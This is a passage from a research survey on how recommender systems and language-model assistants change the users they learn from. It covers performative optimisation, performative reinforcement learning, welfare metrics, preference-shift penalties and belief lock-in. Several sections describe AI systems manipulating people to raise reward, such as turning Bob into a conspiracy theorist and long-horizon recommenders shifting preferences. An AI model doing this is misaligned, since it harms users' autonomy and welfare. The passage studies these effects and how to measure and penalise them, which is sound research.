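Izzo and colleagues tested the method on problems with simulated responses. In one, a seller sets the prices of five goods, and demand falls as prices rise. A seller who treats last week's demand as fixed will always conclude that higher prices bring more revenue. If demand for a good is 6 minus its price and the price can't exceed 5, the seller ends up charging 5 and earning 5, although a price of 3 would earn 9. In the simulation, full retraining stayed at the maximum prices, while performative gradient descent converged to the best prices. On a simulated spam filter, the method reduced the performative risk by about 9% compared with ordinary gradient descent.

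A two-stage method separates experimenting from optimising. Miller and colleagues developed it for cases where each data point is the sum of a base value, which the user would have produced anyway, and a response proportional to the model's parameters. In the first stage, the operator deploys randomly chosen models and estimates the response by regression, then deploys a model with all its parameters at zero to collect base values. In the second stage, which needs no users, the operator adds each candidate model's estimated response to the base values, computes the average loss on the result, and picks the candidate with the lowest loss.

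Anyone who wants to undo a shift will have difficulty getting the base values, because long-standing users can't supply them. The operator would need new users or a holdout group that has never used the system.

The third method is to search by trial deployments, without a model of users. At θ = 0.8, the operator could deploy 0.75 and 0.85 and measure risks of −0.141 and −0.181. Dividing the change in risk by the distance of 0.1 gives a slope of −0.4, which matches the correct value of −0.5θ. Because this method assumes so little, it needs a lot of data. To get within Δ of the best risk with d parameters, it needs on the order of d²/Δ² samples, whereas the two-stage method needs about d/Δ if its assumptions hold. With 100 parameters and a Δ of 0.01, and ignoring constants, that is 100 million samples against 10,000. In Miller and colleagues' simulation of people who adjust their finances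 to get a loan, the two-stage method converged after a few thousand samples, while the search had not converged after a million.

*Regret Minimization with Performative Feedback* (Jagadeesan, Zrnic and Mendler-Dünner, 2022) shows how to search with fewer deployments. Each deployment gives the operator data as well as a risk figure, so he can compute how any other model would have done on that data. If he also knows a limit on how fast the data can move, he can rule out some models without trying them. Suppose he has deployed only θ = 0.8 in the example and knows that the response is at most 0.75. On the data at 0.6, a model at 0.1 would have a loss of −0.055. Deploying it would move the data by at most 0.525, which would change its loss by at most 0.053. Its risk therefore can't be below −0.108, and he can rule it out because the model he has deployed has a risk of −0.16.

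The approach works without convexity, but it scales badly with the number of parameters, d. In the worst case, reducing the remaining gap tenfold takes 10^(d+2) times as many deployments, or 10,000 times as many for two parameters. Zhao (2022) objects in *Optimizing the Performative Risk under Weak Convexity Assumptions* that such a method has to explore the whole range of parameters, which is often infeasible.

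### When following the slope leads to the optimum

Gradient descent is guaranteed to reach the lowest performative risk only if the risk has a suitable shape. The usual requirement is convexity, which ensures that any local minimum is also the lowest point. Even when the loss is convex, users' responses can make the performative risk non-convex.

Miller and colleagues showed that, in the notation of the first section, the performative risk is convex if the sensitivity ε is at most γ/(2β), half the limit below which retraining is sure to converge, provided that a blend of two models does not provoke a worse response than the two separately. This means that every fixed model's average loss on the data induced by the blend must be no higher than its average loss on a mixture, in the same proportions, of the data induced by the two models. When ε is above the threshold, the performative risk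 can fail to be convex even if all the other conditions hold.

The example's sensitivity of 0.75 is above its threshold of 0.5, so the risk isn't convex. The corrected slope still worked there because the two edges are equally good. If instead z = 0.75θ + 0.1, the risk is −0.25θ² − 0.1θ, which is −0.35 at θ = 1 and −0.15 at θ = −1. An operator who starts at −0.5 and follows the corrected slope ends at −1, the worse edge, and can't discover the better one by trying small steps from there.

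For some kinds of response, the risk is convex however strong the feedback is, so any local minimum is also a global minimum. This is true, for example, when a forecast of an election margin shifts the actual margin in proportion to the model's parameters and the loss is the squared error.

Convexity doesn't guarantee that retraining finds the performative optimum, either. For example, an outcome might average 10 whatever the model predicts, but have a standard deviation of half the prediction. Retraining then settles on a prediction of 10, with an average squared error of 25. The performative optimum is 8, with an error of 20. It is below the average outcome because a lower prediction reduces the spread of outcomes.

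Zhao shows that conditions weaker than convexity can be enough, but assumes that the optimal model is also stable. The theorems therefore don't cover the cases where an operator most needs an alternative to retraining.

Many of these results also assume that users' responses change gradually as the model changes. Farina and Perdomo call the assumption that influence is weak and smooth "patently false in practice", because people often act on thresholds. If a doctor treats everyone above a certain predicted risk, a patient's prospects change abruptly when the prediction crosses that threshold. Feeds have similar jumps, since an item either appears on the first screen or doesn't, although averaging over millions of users may smooth them out.

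### When the model of users is wrong

The two-stage method relies on a description of how people respond, and any such description will be partly wrong. *Plug-in Performative Optimization* (Lin and Zrnic, 2023) shows that the chosen model's performative risk exceeds the lowest possible by at most twice the sum of two errors. One is sampling error, which shrinks with more data. The other, which more data can't remove, is the largest gap, over all models, between the true risk and the risk the operator would calculate from the best-fitting version of the description.

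Their coin-flip example, with numbers filled in, shows both the drawback and the benefit. Let θ be the predicted probability that a user clicks, and let the actual probability be 0.5 + 0.1θ + 0.2θ². The operator assumes this probability is a straight line, 0.5 + bθ. If he tries predictions spread evenly from 0 to 1, his estimate of b approaches 0.25 and he chooses a prediction of 0.75.

| Choice | Prediction | Average squared error |
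|---|---|---|
| Ordinary retraining | 0.65 | 0.228 |
| Two-stage method with the wrong curve | 0.75 | 0.219 |
| Performative optimum | 1.00 | 0.200 |

With the wrong curve, he gets only a third of the possible gain, but he still does better than with retraining. Lin and Zrnic conclude that a faulty model of users can be better than none, as long as it isn't too far off.

The estimate of users' response can also be too far off to improve on retraining. In the first section's example, an operator who estimates the response at 0.4 instead of 0.75 calculates a risk of +0.1θ² and so chooses θ = 0, as retraining would have. Any estimate below 0.5 leads to the same choice.

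Users who respond slowly cause this kind of underestimate. Suppose the data start at 0 and move half of the remaining way towards 0.75θ in each round. An operator who measures after one round finds a response of 0.375 and picks the worst model. If he waits for a second round, he finds 0.56 and picks an edge. *How to Learn when Data Gradually Reacts to Your Model* (Izzo, Ying and Zou, 2021) adapts performative gradient descent to populations whose data depend on their earlier state as well as on the current model. The adapted method provably converges under certain conditions and outperformed earlier methods in the paper's experiments. For an operator without such a method, the safest check is to extend the trial and see whether the estimated response is still growing.

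### Policies that change their own environment

Recommenders increasingly use reinforcement learning, which trains a policy (a rule for choosing an action in each situation) to collect as much reward as possible over time. In the usual theory, the environment is described by rewards and transitions (the probabilities of moving from one situation to the next), and both are assumed to be fixed.

That theory can already cover some user shifts. If the situation includes the user's lean, a policy that moves her lean causes a transition, and training will take the later rewards into account. The problem is harder when deploying a policy changes the rewards and transitions themselves, for example because users learn what kind of system they are using and behave differently towards it.

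*Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2022) extends the ideas of stability and optimality to this case. Its simplest example has one situation and two actions, a and b. If the policy takes action a with probability θ, then a earns ½ − εθ and b earns ½ + εθ. For example, b could be a favourite genre that people enjoy more after an occasional break from it. Whenever θ is above zero, b earns more, so a retrained policy always takes b. It then earns ½ per step, and retraining doesn't change it because switching to a would earn no more. A policy with θ = ¼ would earn ½ + ε/8, but repeated retraining never reaches it. With ε at 0.2, the difference is small, 0.525 instead of 0.5.

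Mandal and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges to a stable policy if the objective includes a large enough penalty on concentrating visits on a few situations and actions. For example, with ten situations, rewards and transitions that respond to the policy with a sensitivity of 0.01, and future rewards discounted by a tenth per step, the penalty's coefficient must exceed about two million, while the total reward can't exceed 10. A policy trained that way would hardly respond to rewards. In the team's simulated grid world, a coefficient of 1 was often enough, but retraining failed at that setting when the other agents reacted too abruptly to the policy. *Performative Reinforcement Learning with Linear Markov Decision Process* (Mandal and Radanović, 2024) extends the convergence result to environments with very many situations, again for stable policies only.

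*Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Huang, 2025) gave the first method that provably reaches the optimal policy with a number of trial deployments that grows only polynomially as the required precision tightens. In each round, the operator draws random directions, shifts the current policy slightly forwards and backwards along each one, and deploys every shifted policy long enough to measure its total reward in the environment it produces. The operator uses the differences to estimate the slope of the reward with respect to the policy. For each situation, the operator then picks the action with the highest estimated slope and moves the policy part of the way towards it, while keeping a minimum probability for every other action.

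The guarantee needs three assumptions. Rewards and transitions must change smoothly with the policy, every situation must come up often enough under any policy, and a bonus for randomness in the policy must outweigh the policy's effect on its environment. The third assumption is very restrictive. By the paper's formula, with ten equally common situations, two actions and the same discount as before, the sensitivity of the transitions must be below about two millionths. If only rewards respond to the policy, with the same sensitivity of 0.01 for all policies, the assumption can hold, but the bonus needs a weight of more than 500 when rewards are at most 1 per step. With a bonus that large, the optimal policy chooses between the two actions with nearly equal probability.

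Chen and Huang's experiment is more encouraging than their theorem. In a simulated environment with a bonus weight of only 0.5, their method ended with a higher value than repeated retraining, whether or not they counted the bonus. One simulation can't show how often that would happen, but it suggests that the method can work well outside the conditions of the proof.

As the section on exploration explained, choosing predictions at random from a mixture of models gives stability however people respond. *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, 2026) shows that the guarantee is weaker for policies. A mixture of policies can always become locally stable, meaning that no slight change to its choices would improve its results. But it may not be globally stable, because a different policy might do better in the environments that the mixture produces.

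A two-stage obstacle course illustrates the difference. Each stage offers two actions, one safe and one fatal, and the same action is safe at both. The environment makes whichever action the policy slightly favours the fatal one. Suppose each run uses one of two policies, chosen with equal probability, and each policy slightly favours a different action. The survival rate at each stage is about one half, so about a quarter of the runs survive both. Changing the choice at one stage gains nothing on average, because either action is equally likely to be the safe one. But a policy that took the same action at both stages would survive half of these runs.

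Mandal proves that a mixture can get close to global stability if the transitions always stay close to some fixed reference, though a gap may remain. With the same discount and transitions within 0.01 of the reference, the theorem allows a gap of 9 when the total reward is at most 10. The proven minimum gap, for a learner with a limited number of trials, is only about 0.01, so the true gap could be almost anywhere between the two. A globally stable mixture also may not be good, because the definition compares it with other policies only in the environments the mixture has already produced.

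### What it would cost to try this on people

All the tests described in this section used simulated responses, and none of these papers reports a field deployment. The papers prove that the methods work if people respond as assumed. It is still unknown whether users of a real feed respond that way, and finding out will take trial deployments.

The main burden of performative gradient descent is the number of deployments it needs. Izzo and colleagues consider their method practical because many systems already update every few days, but users may adjust too slowly even for the few dozen deployments a year that Farina and Perdomo expect of a large platform. Stray and colleagues suspected in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge that people need about three months to adjust to a change. If so, an operator who waits for them can deploy only four times a year. With ten settings, the method would need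 ten deployments, or two and a half years, before its first corrected step.

Running trials at the same time on separate groups of users saves time, but methods that work in rounds must still run the rounds one after another. Ignoring constants, Chen and Huang's method needs about 100 rounds of 200 trial policies each for a precision of 0.1. Even if all 200 ran at once, 100 rounds of three months would take 25 years. The two-stage method suits users who respond slowly much better, because its experiments don't depend on one another's results. An operator could try 20 combinations of ten settings on 20 groups for three months, estimate the users' response once, and do the rest on a computer. The groups would have to be separate enough not to influence one another's content, and separating them would bring the losses that Shen and colleagues measured at Snap.

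Trials can also harm the people in them. To learn how users respond to a worse model, the operator has to give some of them a worse model, and the experiment on X suggests that they may not recover when the trial ends. If they don't, a second trial on the same users will give distorted measurements, because the first has already changed them. Each trial therefore needs new users, and the operator should test only settings that he would be willing to leave in place.

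### Optimal for the chosen score

Suppose all these difficulties were solved, and an operator knew exactly how the user in the two-topic model responds. If she has settled at a lean of x, her feed has the same lean, so topic A has a share of (1 + x)/2 in both her interest and her feed, and topic B has (1 − x)/2. If she clicks on an item with a probability equal to her interest in its topic, her long-run click rate is

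((1 + x)/2)² + ((1 − x)/2)² = (1 + x²)/2

That is 50% at balance, 52% at a lean of 0.2, and 100% at either extreme. Full entrenchment is the performative optimum for clicks.

An operator who optimised long-run clicks would therefore show her only topic A, moving her from 0.2 to 0.9 in three rounds instead of the six that ordinary retraining takes. The operator would also move a user who starts at exactly 0. Ordinary retraining leaves that user there, and moving her would not make the next click more likely, since every mix gets 50%. But it would increase long-run clicks, because she will click more once she has a favourite.

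Training for results after users respond would optimize a different score just as effectively. If the operator subtracted x² from the click rate, the long-run score would be (1 − x²)/2, which is highest at balance (x = 0). The best policy would then return the user to balance and keep her there for as long as the operator used that score.

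## Choosing a measure of long-term welfare

An operator who can train a system for results that appear after users respond must still choose which results to count, because counting clicks can reward entrenchment. Platforms and researchers have proposed four alternatives: how often users return, how they answer surveys, what they say they want when asked to reflect, and a penalty for changing users.

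### Return visits

Retention measures whether people choose to come back, usually by counting daily or monthly active users. The case for it is that people may click on a misleading headline, but they eventually stop visiting a feed that keeps disappointing them.

A return visit comes hours or days later, so the operator can't easily tell which item caused it. Most large platforms instead rank by a weighted sum of predicted reactions, such as the chance of a click and the chance of a comment, and an operator can look for the weights that bring the most people back. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), which reports on a workshop of 18 people, including staff of seven large platforms, says there is no agreed way to do this. Testing weights by experiment takes many large, long trials. Estimating them from logs is more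 precise but confuses the causes of return visits with differences between users, since people who write long comments may be the ones who would have returned anyway.

Short trials can also mislead. When YouTube demoted videos that it classed as trashy or in the style of a tabloid, people were watching 0.5% less three weeks later, but by three months they were watching more than a holdout group. Facebook did the reverse, removing many quality terms from the ranking formula for a random group of users. After a month, these users were more active by most measures and viewed about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active. Cunningham and colleagues say that launch tests usually last one to two weeks. In both cases, a test that short would have favoured the feed that people used less in the long run. The public record of these experiments is limited to leaked documents and an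 executive's account, and it doesn't show why the effects reversed.

The reason is clearer in advertising. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) warn in *Focusing on the Long-term* that an effect measured during an experiment may not predict the effect once users have changed their behaviour. Their companion post, *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (2015), says the change they tracked on Google's search page was in how inclined people were to interact with ads at all. That is a user shift, and a test that ends before people have learned to ignore the ads will miss it. Very long comparisons are feasible. Collis's *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* describes a nine-year experiment that used a holdout group Facebook already kept for its own testing.

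Measuring retention catches harms that eventually drive people away, but it misses harmful changes that make them return more often. It also counts a compulsive visit the same as a welcome one. Definitions of retention also vary widely. *Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems* (2024) tested a ranking change by whether people returned the next day, which is too soon for most disappointment to show.

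Lengthening the period doesn't solve the problem, because some ways of influencing people raise reward only in the long run. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* describes a system that can turn a man named Bob into a conspiracy theorist. The first conspiracy video lowers the system's reward by 100 points because Bob dislikes it, but each later one adds 100 because he now likes them. The change therefore increases total reward only if the system plans at least three steps ahead. The paper proves a general result for irreversible changes: if the average reward after the change is higher than any policy could get without it, a system that plans far enough ahead will always make the change. The two-topic model has the same structure, because the user's steady click rate is highest at the extremes.

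### Survey answers

Platforms also ask people directly, usually about a single item. To turn the answers into a training target, the operator shows the question under a small random share of items, trains a model to predict the answer for every other pairing of user and item, and adds the prediction to the ranking score. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop already used such surveys. One of them reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, so the predictions account for only about 4% of the variation. The top of a ranking built on them will contain many items whose appeal the model has overestimated.

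*Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He et al., 2026) describes a full system at the Chinese video platform Kuaishou. Once someone has watched seven seconds or half of a video, the app asks "Are you satisfied with this video?" They can answer satisfied, dissatisfied or uncertain. The question appears on about 0.5% of views, and fewer than 2% of people who see it respond, so a million views produce about 5,000 questionnaires and fewer than 100 answers.

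With so few answers, a single model trained on all the data would learn mostly from the clicks. The team therefore trained a separate small network on the answers to score videos that people rated higher above those they rated lower. The main model still learns from behaviour, but an extra term in its loss pulls its rankings towards the small network's. Both keep updating as new data arrive.

In a seven-day test on 5.1% of traffic, satisfied survey answers rose by 0.9% in one part of the app and 0.5% in another, while dissatisfied answers fell by 0.7% and 1.1%, respectively. Watch time rose by about half a percent. The model updated throughout the test, but a week gives users' tastes very little time to change, and the test didn't measure whether they had. Li and colleagues support the survey's validity by showing that people engage more than usual with videos they call satisfying. This suggests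 that people answer honestly, but the more closely their answers follow engagement, the less those answers can correct for its flaws as a measure of welfare.

A survey question about the current video can detect a mismatch between a user and her feed, but not that the feed removed the mismatch by changing her. Suppose the user in the two-topic model reports satisfaction of 1 − (s − x)², where s is the lean of her feed and x is her own, so a perfect match scores 1. Under ordinary retraining, her satisfaction starts at 0.97, falls to 0.91 while the feed moves toward the extreme faster than she does, and rises to 0.99 by the sixth round, when she has nearly reached the extreme. Once she has settled, she is perfectly satisfied, as she would have been at balance or at 0.2 with a feed that matched her.

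Survey averages can also rise without anyone becoming happier. If 600 of 1,000 users are satisfied and 200 of the others leave, satisfaction goes from 60% to 75%. Among those who stay, willingness to answer may depend on mood. *USM* (2024) adjusts for differences in willingness to answer by predicting who will submit a survey. In *Uncertainty as Remedy* (2026), a correction for bias in satisfaction labels improved on Kuaishou's system in a live test. The test measured retention, viewing and interactions such as likes, so it can't show whether users were better off by any standard outside the app.

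The wording of survey questions also matters. People answer differently when asked whether a post makes them angry and whether it would make others angry, and "worth your time" is a standard so easily met that it hardly separates good posts from very good ones. Cunningham and colleagues note that a platform can try different questions until it finds an innocuous one that justifies a more controversial demotion. An operator who does this is using the survey to defend a standard they chose themselves.

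When surveys ask about people's lives instead of single videos, ranking changes rarely move the answers enough to measure. Facebook surveyed 100,000 people in 2018 to compare a major ranking change with a six-month holdout, and found no difference in general well-being. Effects on such broad outcomes are typically below 0.05 standard deviations after one to six months. Detecting even a 0.05 effect takes about 6,300 people per group, which a big platform could manage as an occasional check but not as a signal for daily training.

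### Preferences stated on reflection

A third option is to ask people what they want to be shown, which can differ from what they enjoy or react to. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) measured this difference in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*. In February 2023, they collected two sets of tweets for each of 806 Twitter users in the US: the ten that the engagement-based ranking would have shown first, and the ten most recent from accounts the person followed. Participants read all the tweets in random order and said, for each one, whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

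The engagement ranking did slightly better than the chronological one overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but worse on political tweets, by 0.18, so it was not simply giving people the political tweets they wanted. It also selected tweets that expressed more anger (0.47) and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents (0.24), and reading these tweets made people feel worse about those opponents (0.17).

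The researchers then built a third feed for each person from the ten tweets that person had rated highest out of about twenty. It was less angry, partisan and hostile than the engagement feed. But nearly all of the fall in partisanship came from showing fewer tweets from the other side, and nearly all of the fall in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common. Readers' feelings about either party did not differ significantly between the two feeds. Breaking ties in favour of less hostile tweets reduced the hostility without giving people more from their own side, but it added a second standard that the participants had not asked for.

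An operator who retrained on such answers could therefore narrow people's politics while following their instructions exactly. It is unknown whether this would happen. The study captured only one moment and used a tiny pool of tweets. Half of the pool came from the engagement ranking, so participants had few civil tweets from their opponents to choose. They also answered seconds after reading each tweet, which left little time for reflection.

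General values may be a steadier standard than users' judgments of single posts. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared the feeds of 715 US users of X with how those users ranked 19 basic values, such as tradition and caring for others. The posts available from accounts they followed matched their values moderately well (average rank correlation 0.30), but those the algorithm promoted ran slightly against their values (−0.15). The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a replication the Republican figure was slightly positive.

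Replies are the likely cause. People liked and reposted things that fitted their values but replied to things that fitted them poorly or not at all, and X's published code gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Epstein and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, a loop in which people argue with a post, the system learns to show them more posts like it, and they argue again. If they are right, an operator could weaken the loop by changing which reactions the system is trained on, before attempting the more ambitious task of measuring welfare.

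None of these field studies tracked what users wanted through several rounds of retraining. The Facebook comparison ran for two years, which was long enough, but its results describe users' activity rather than their preferences. The studies that asked people about their preferences or values did so only once, and the Kuaishou test lasted a week.

### Whose judgement counts

Better measurement would not settle which preferences to judge by when a system changes what someone wants. For example, Bob might start out wanting no conspiracy videos, now or later, and end up wanting them always. No policy would then be best by both his original and his new preferences.

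One answer is to trust the person at each moment, since she is the one living through it. A recommender does this when it adds up engagement over time, as does a survey about the current video. The objection is that this rewards the system for changing her, as with Bob. Trusting her final judgement has a better rationale, because people often understand their lives better in hindsight, but it ignores her earlier objections. In the paper's example, Alice asks an assistant to help her eat healthily, and the assistant learns that calming her worries about health makes her more satisfied in the end than nagging would. She ends up content with an outcome that would have horrified her earlier self.

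That suggests letting the user's earlier self decide, before the system has influenced her. This has two serious problems. First, people learn, and a system that serves only what someone wanted at 20 will work against what she has learned by 30. Second, measurement may begin too late. If the operator first records Bob's wishes when he is already a conspiracy theorist, those wishes already reflect the damage, and the system will work to keep him that way. Asking him again periodically doesn't necessarily help, because he will repeat that he is happy as he is.

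A system that optimizes for a person's initial wishes can still change that person. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* adapts a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. A system that serves his initial ambition will push him to become a poet, change him into someone who is miserable as one, and keep him in that life.

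A third possible judge of a user's welfare is the person she would have become without the system. This choice allows for ordinary growth and gives the system no credit for preferences it created. However, it rules out using the system to become someone better than she would have been otherwise, which is the purpose of a tutor and may be part of the appeal of a good music service. The operator also can't observe this person and has to estimate her preferences from a holdout group or a model.

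The most cautious proposal accepts a policy only if it is at least as good as having no system according to every set of preferences the user could come to hold. Among the policies that pass, the operator picks one that can't be improved according to one set of preferences without becoming worse according to another. This rule forbids turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist, because the original Bob objects. However, it may forbid nearly everything. The paper argues that if no policy passes, the operator should reconsider whether to build the system at all. The rule also counts preferences that the user would develop only under the system's influence, so these can block a policy that the user actually wants.

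The hardest problem is deciding which changes are legitimate, because the scores don't measure that. Bob's case is mathematically the same as that of a man who hates exercise, is coaxed into it, and then wouldn't want to give it up. Most people would approve of the change in that man and condemn the change in Bob, but an objective based only on the scores has to treat them alike. Someone must therefore specify in advance which kinds of change are acceptable for which kinds of content. An operator can reasonably be stricter about politics or gambling than about jazz.

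### Penalising the shifts a system causes

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, turned two of these positions into a training method. The operator must first forecast how a recommender would change people, without deploying it:

1. Collect logs of what past recommenders showed each user and what she chose.
2. Train a neural network that reads a user's history and outputs a probability for each set of preferences she might have next.
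3. Convert those preferences into a predicted choice from the next list. An item's chance is proportional to how common it is in the list, multiplied by e raised to the power of β times how well it matches her preferences. A higher β means that she picks her favourites more consistently.
4. Adjust the network until the predicted choices fit the real ones.
5. To test a new recommender, let it produce a list, draw a simulated choice, add both to the history and repeat.

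The third step is an assumption that can't be fully checked against the logs, since different preferences combined with a different rule for choosing could produce the same clicks. In the experiments, the method tolerated an assumed rule that was moderately wrong. It also needs logs from varied recommenders, because the network has to predict reactions to feeds that nobody has seen. For users whom a system has already changed, a second network estimates their initial preferences from their later behaviour, and the simulation then replays their history under a different recommender. An operator trying to undo a shift would need this version, which was somewhat less accurate.

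Next, the operator has to say which changes are acceptable. Carroll and colleagues define "safe shifts" as changes that the operator is willing to trust, without claiming that all others are bad. They use two: no change from the user's initial preferences, and whatever change would occur if she saw random recommendations. They call the second "natural preference shifts" and treat it as a rough stand-in for having no recommender. The penalty for an item is the difference between how much it appeals to her now and how much it would have appealed to her with the safe preferences. With both penalties included, the objective reduces to a weighted sum of the scores that the same choices get under her current, initial and natural preferences.

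In the simulation, preferences and items are directions on a circle, and an item's appeal is the cosine of the angle between them. Users' preferences start at around 130 degrees. Suppose a system has moved one user's preferences to 270 degrees and shows her an item there. Random recommendations would have moved them to 80 degrees, which we call her natural preferences. The item scores 1 by her current preferences, −0.77 by her initial ones and −0.98 by her natural ones, for a total of −0.75. If her preferences had stayed at 130 degrees and she had seen an item there, the scores would have been 1, 1 and 0.64, for a total of 2.64.

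The simulated users drift towards preferences that they expect their feed to satisfy. They also choose most consistently when their preferences are near 80 or 270 degrees, especially 270, so a system gets more engagement from users who have moved there. The researchers compared short-sighted recommenders, which consider only the next choice, with long-horizon ones trained by reinforcement learning. The table gives average cumulative scores over 1,000 simulated histories for recommenders trained directly on the simulated users.

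| Recommender | By current preferences | By initial preferences | By natural preferences | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Short-sighted, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-horizon, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without a penalty, the long-horizon system got the most engagement, by giving people things they would not have wanted before it changed them. The short-sighted system moved users in the same direction, but less far. The penalised long-horizon system had the highest total, as expected, because it was trained to maximise that total. The more informative result is that it got 30% less engagement than the unpenalised long-horizon system, but only 8% less than the short-sighted one.

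A real operator would have to train on the learned model of users. With this training, the penalised system still scored far higher than the unpenalised one on the true users, with a total of 15.52 against 3.36. But the learned model overestimated the unpenalised system, predicting a total of 7.17 instead of 3.36 and a score by natural preferences of +1.48 instead of −1.83. It ranked the two systems correctly but predicted a benefit where there was harm. An operator could therefore use such a model to compare recommenders, but shouldn't rely on it to certify that one is harmless.

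Carroll and colleagues designed the simulation to reward manipulation, and real users may respond differently. They also didn't repeat the cycle, in which an operator would fit a new user model to people the previous recommender had already affected.

### How the penalty depends on its baseline

Suppose the operator takes the steady click rate in the two-topic model, (1 + x²)/2 at a lean of x, and subtracts a penalty for distance from the user's starting lean of 0.2:

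score = (1 + x²)/2 − c(x − 0.2)²

If c is 0.625 or less, full entrenchment at x = 1 still has the highest score, because the extra clicks outweigh the penalty. Above that value, the best lean is 0.4c/(2c − 1), which is 0.4 when c is 1 and 0.27 when c is 2. No finite penalty returns her to 0.2, because a small move from there towards topic A always adds more to the score through clicks than the penalty subtracts. The penalty therefore weakens entrenchment without removing it, and the effect lasts only as long as the operator keeps the penalty.

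The penalty works far better alongside a score that doesn't reward extremes. If the operator replaces the click rate with the satisfaction score used earlier, every steady state scores 1 before the penalty, so any positive c makes 0.2 the best lean. A survey that can't detect entrenchment is therefore still useful, because it doesn't counteract the penalty, which can detect it.

Everything now rests on the 0.2. The next table shows the best lean for other baselines, with clicks as the main score.

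| Baseline for the penalty | Baseline lean | Best lean, c = 1 | Best lean, c = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random feed, evenly split | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Her lean when she joined | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.27 |
| Random feed, catalogue 80% topic A | 0.6 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Her lean after six rounds of retraining | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |

Two of these baselines are "natural" in Carroll and colleagues' sense, because they come from random recommendations. They differ only in what creators uploaded, but one leads to balance and the other to a strong preference for topic A. If earlier rankings encouraged creators to make more of topic A, the natural baseline contains the influence that the operator wanted to remove. In the last row, the operator starts measuring after the damage has occurred, and would need a c above 5 to stop full entrenchment from being optimal.

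Updating the baseline at each retraining is worse still. With c at 1, the best lean is twice the baseline, so a user who starts at 0.2 moves to 0.4, then 0.8, then 1. At each step, the operator can report that he penalised any departure from her preferences. With c at 2, she reaches 1 in six updates instead of three.

A fixed baseline avoids this but brings back the objection to the earlier self, that people are entitled to change. One compromise is to move each user's baseline by the average change among similar people in a holdout group. If an election makes everyone more interested in topic A, the baseline rises with them, and the system doesn't hold its users back. But this adjustment doesn't account for changes particular to one user. If she takes up topic A because a friend introduced her to it, the penalty will count her new interest as an effect of the system unless she can tell the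 operator otherwise.

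## Applying the interventions to language-model assistants

A language-model assistant such as ChatGPT writes its answers instead of picking items from a list. Developers first train a model to continue text, mostly written by people, and then train it further on judgements of its answers. The usual method for this second stage is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate or compare answers, and developers train a reward model to predict those ratings, then train the assistant to produce answers with high predicted ratings.

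Training on user ratings becomes repeated retraining when the next ratings come from people who already use the assistant. Its answers may have changed what they believe, how they write or what they consider a good answer. Retraining can also use ordinary conversation. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) describes a way to train on users' follow-up messages, without needing ratings. If a user complains that she asked for a plain yes or no, the method makes the assistant less likely to produce the words that went against her request.

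### One model for everyone

A feed is usually fitted to each person separately, but most users of an assistant share one model. Sharing a model can bring two groups together while pulling both to one side, as with the shared feed in the bridging example. If half of an assistant's users in the two-topic model start at 0.5 and half at −0.1, retraining on their average takes both groups to the same extreme, whereas personalised feeds would take them to opposite extremes. The warning sign for an assistant is therefore a loss of variety across the population, which would appear as an improvement on a measure of polarisation.

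An assistant also has no catalogue, so a developer can't cap a topic's share or reserve slots for new items. The developer has to change the model's training data, reward or instructions instead.

Sharing a model can make people's writing more alike even without retraining, and retraining need not increase the effect. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen, 2026) models writers who settle on a weighted average of their preferred style and the assistant's. Suppose two writers would naturally use some phrase in 80% and 20% of their texts, the assistant uses it in 90%, and each writer gives the assistant half the weight. If the assistant never changes, the writers settle at 85% and 55%. If the developer keeps retraining it on their writing, the assistant moves to 50% and the writers settle at 65% and 35%. The gap between the writers shrinks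 from 60 points to 30 in both cases. Retraining changes the norm they converge towards, here bringing it closer to their average preference. The result depends on each writer's preferred style never changing, much as Hardt's optimistic result for watch time depended on a fixed level of quality.

### The lock-in hypothesis

In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) considered people without that anchor. They proposed that the loop between assistants and users will eventually lead a population to a false belief that contrary evidence can hardly shift.

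In their mathematical model, users estimate an unknown number from their own noisy measurements. The assistant combines all the users' current estimates, and each user combines the assistant's estimate with her own measurements. Everyone treats what comes back as independent evidence, although part of it is their own earlier belief. If the assistant gives each user's estimate a weight of λ₁, and each of n users gives the assistant's estimate a weight of λ₂, then one trip around the loop multiplies the confidence attached to old evidence by

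n × λ₁ × λ₂

The group locks in when the multiplier is above 1. With 100 users, weights slightly above 0.1 are enough to cause this. At a multiplier of 1.1, a belief comes back 117 times as strong after 50 trips. New measurements arrive at a constant rate, so they count for less and less. At 0.9, 0.5% of the belief's original strength is left after the same number of trips, and the estimates converge to the truth.

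In the theorem, a "false" estimate is only one that never reaches the exact truth. With 100 users and a multiplier of 1.1, the model's equations imply a final error of about 2% of the typical error in a single measurement, since the group still averages a lot of early evidence. The group's certainty is the bigger problem, because it grows exponentially and makes the estimate almost impossible to correct. The final error could also be much larger if users began with the same mistake, a case the model excludes by assuming their measurement errors are independent.

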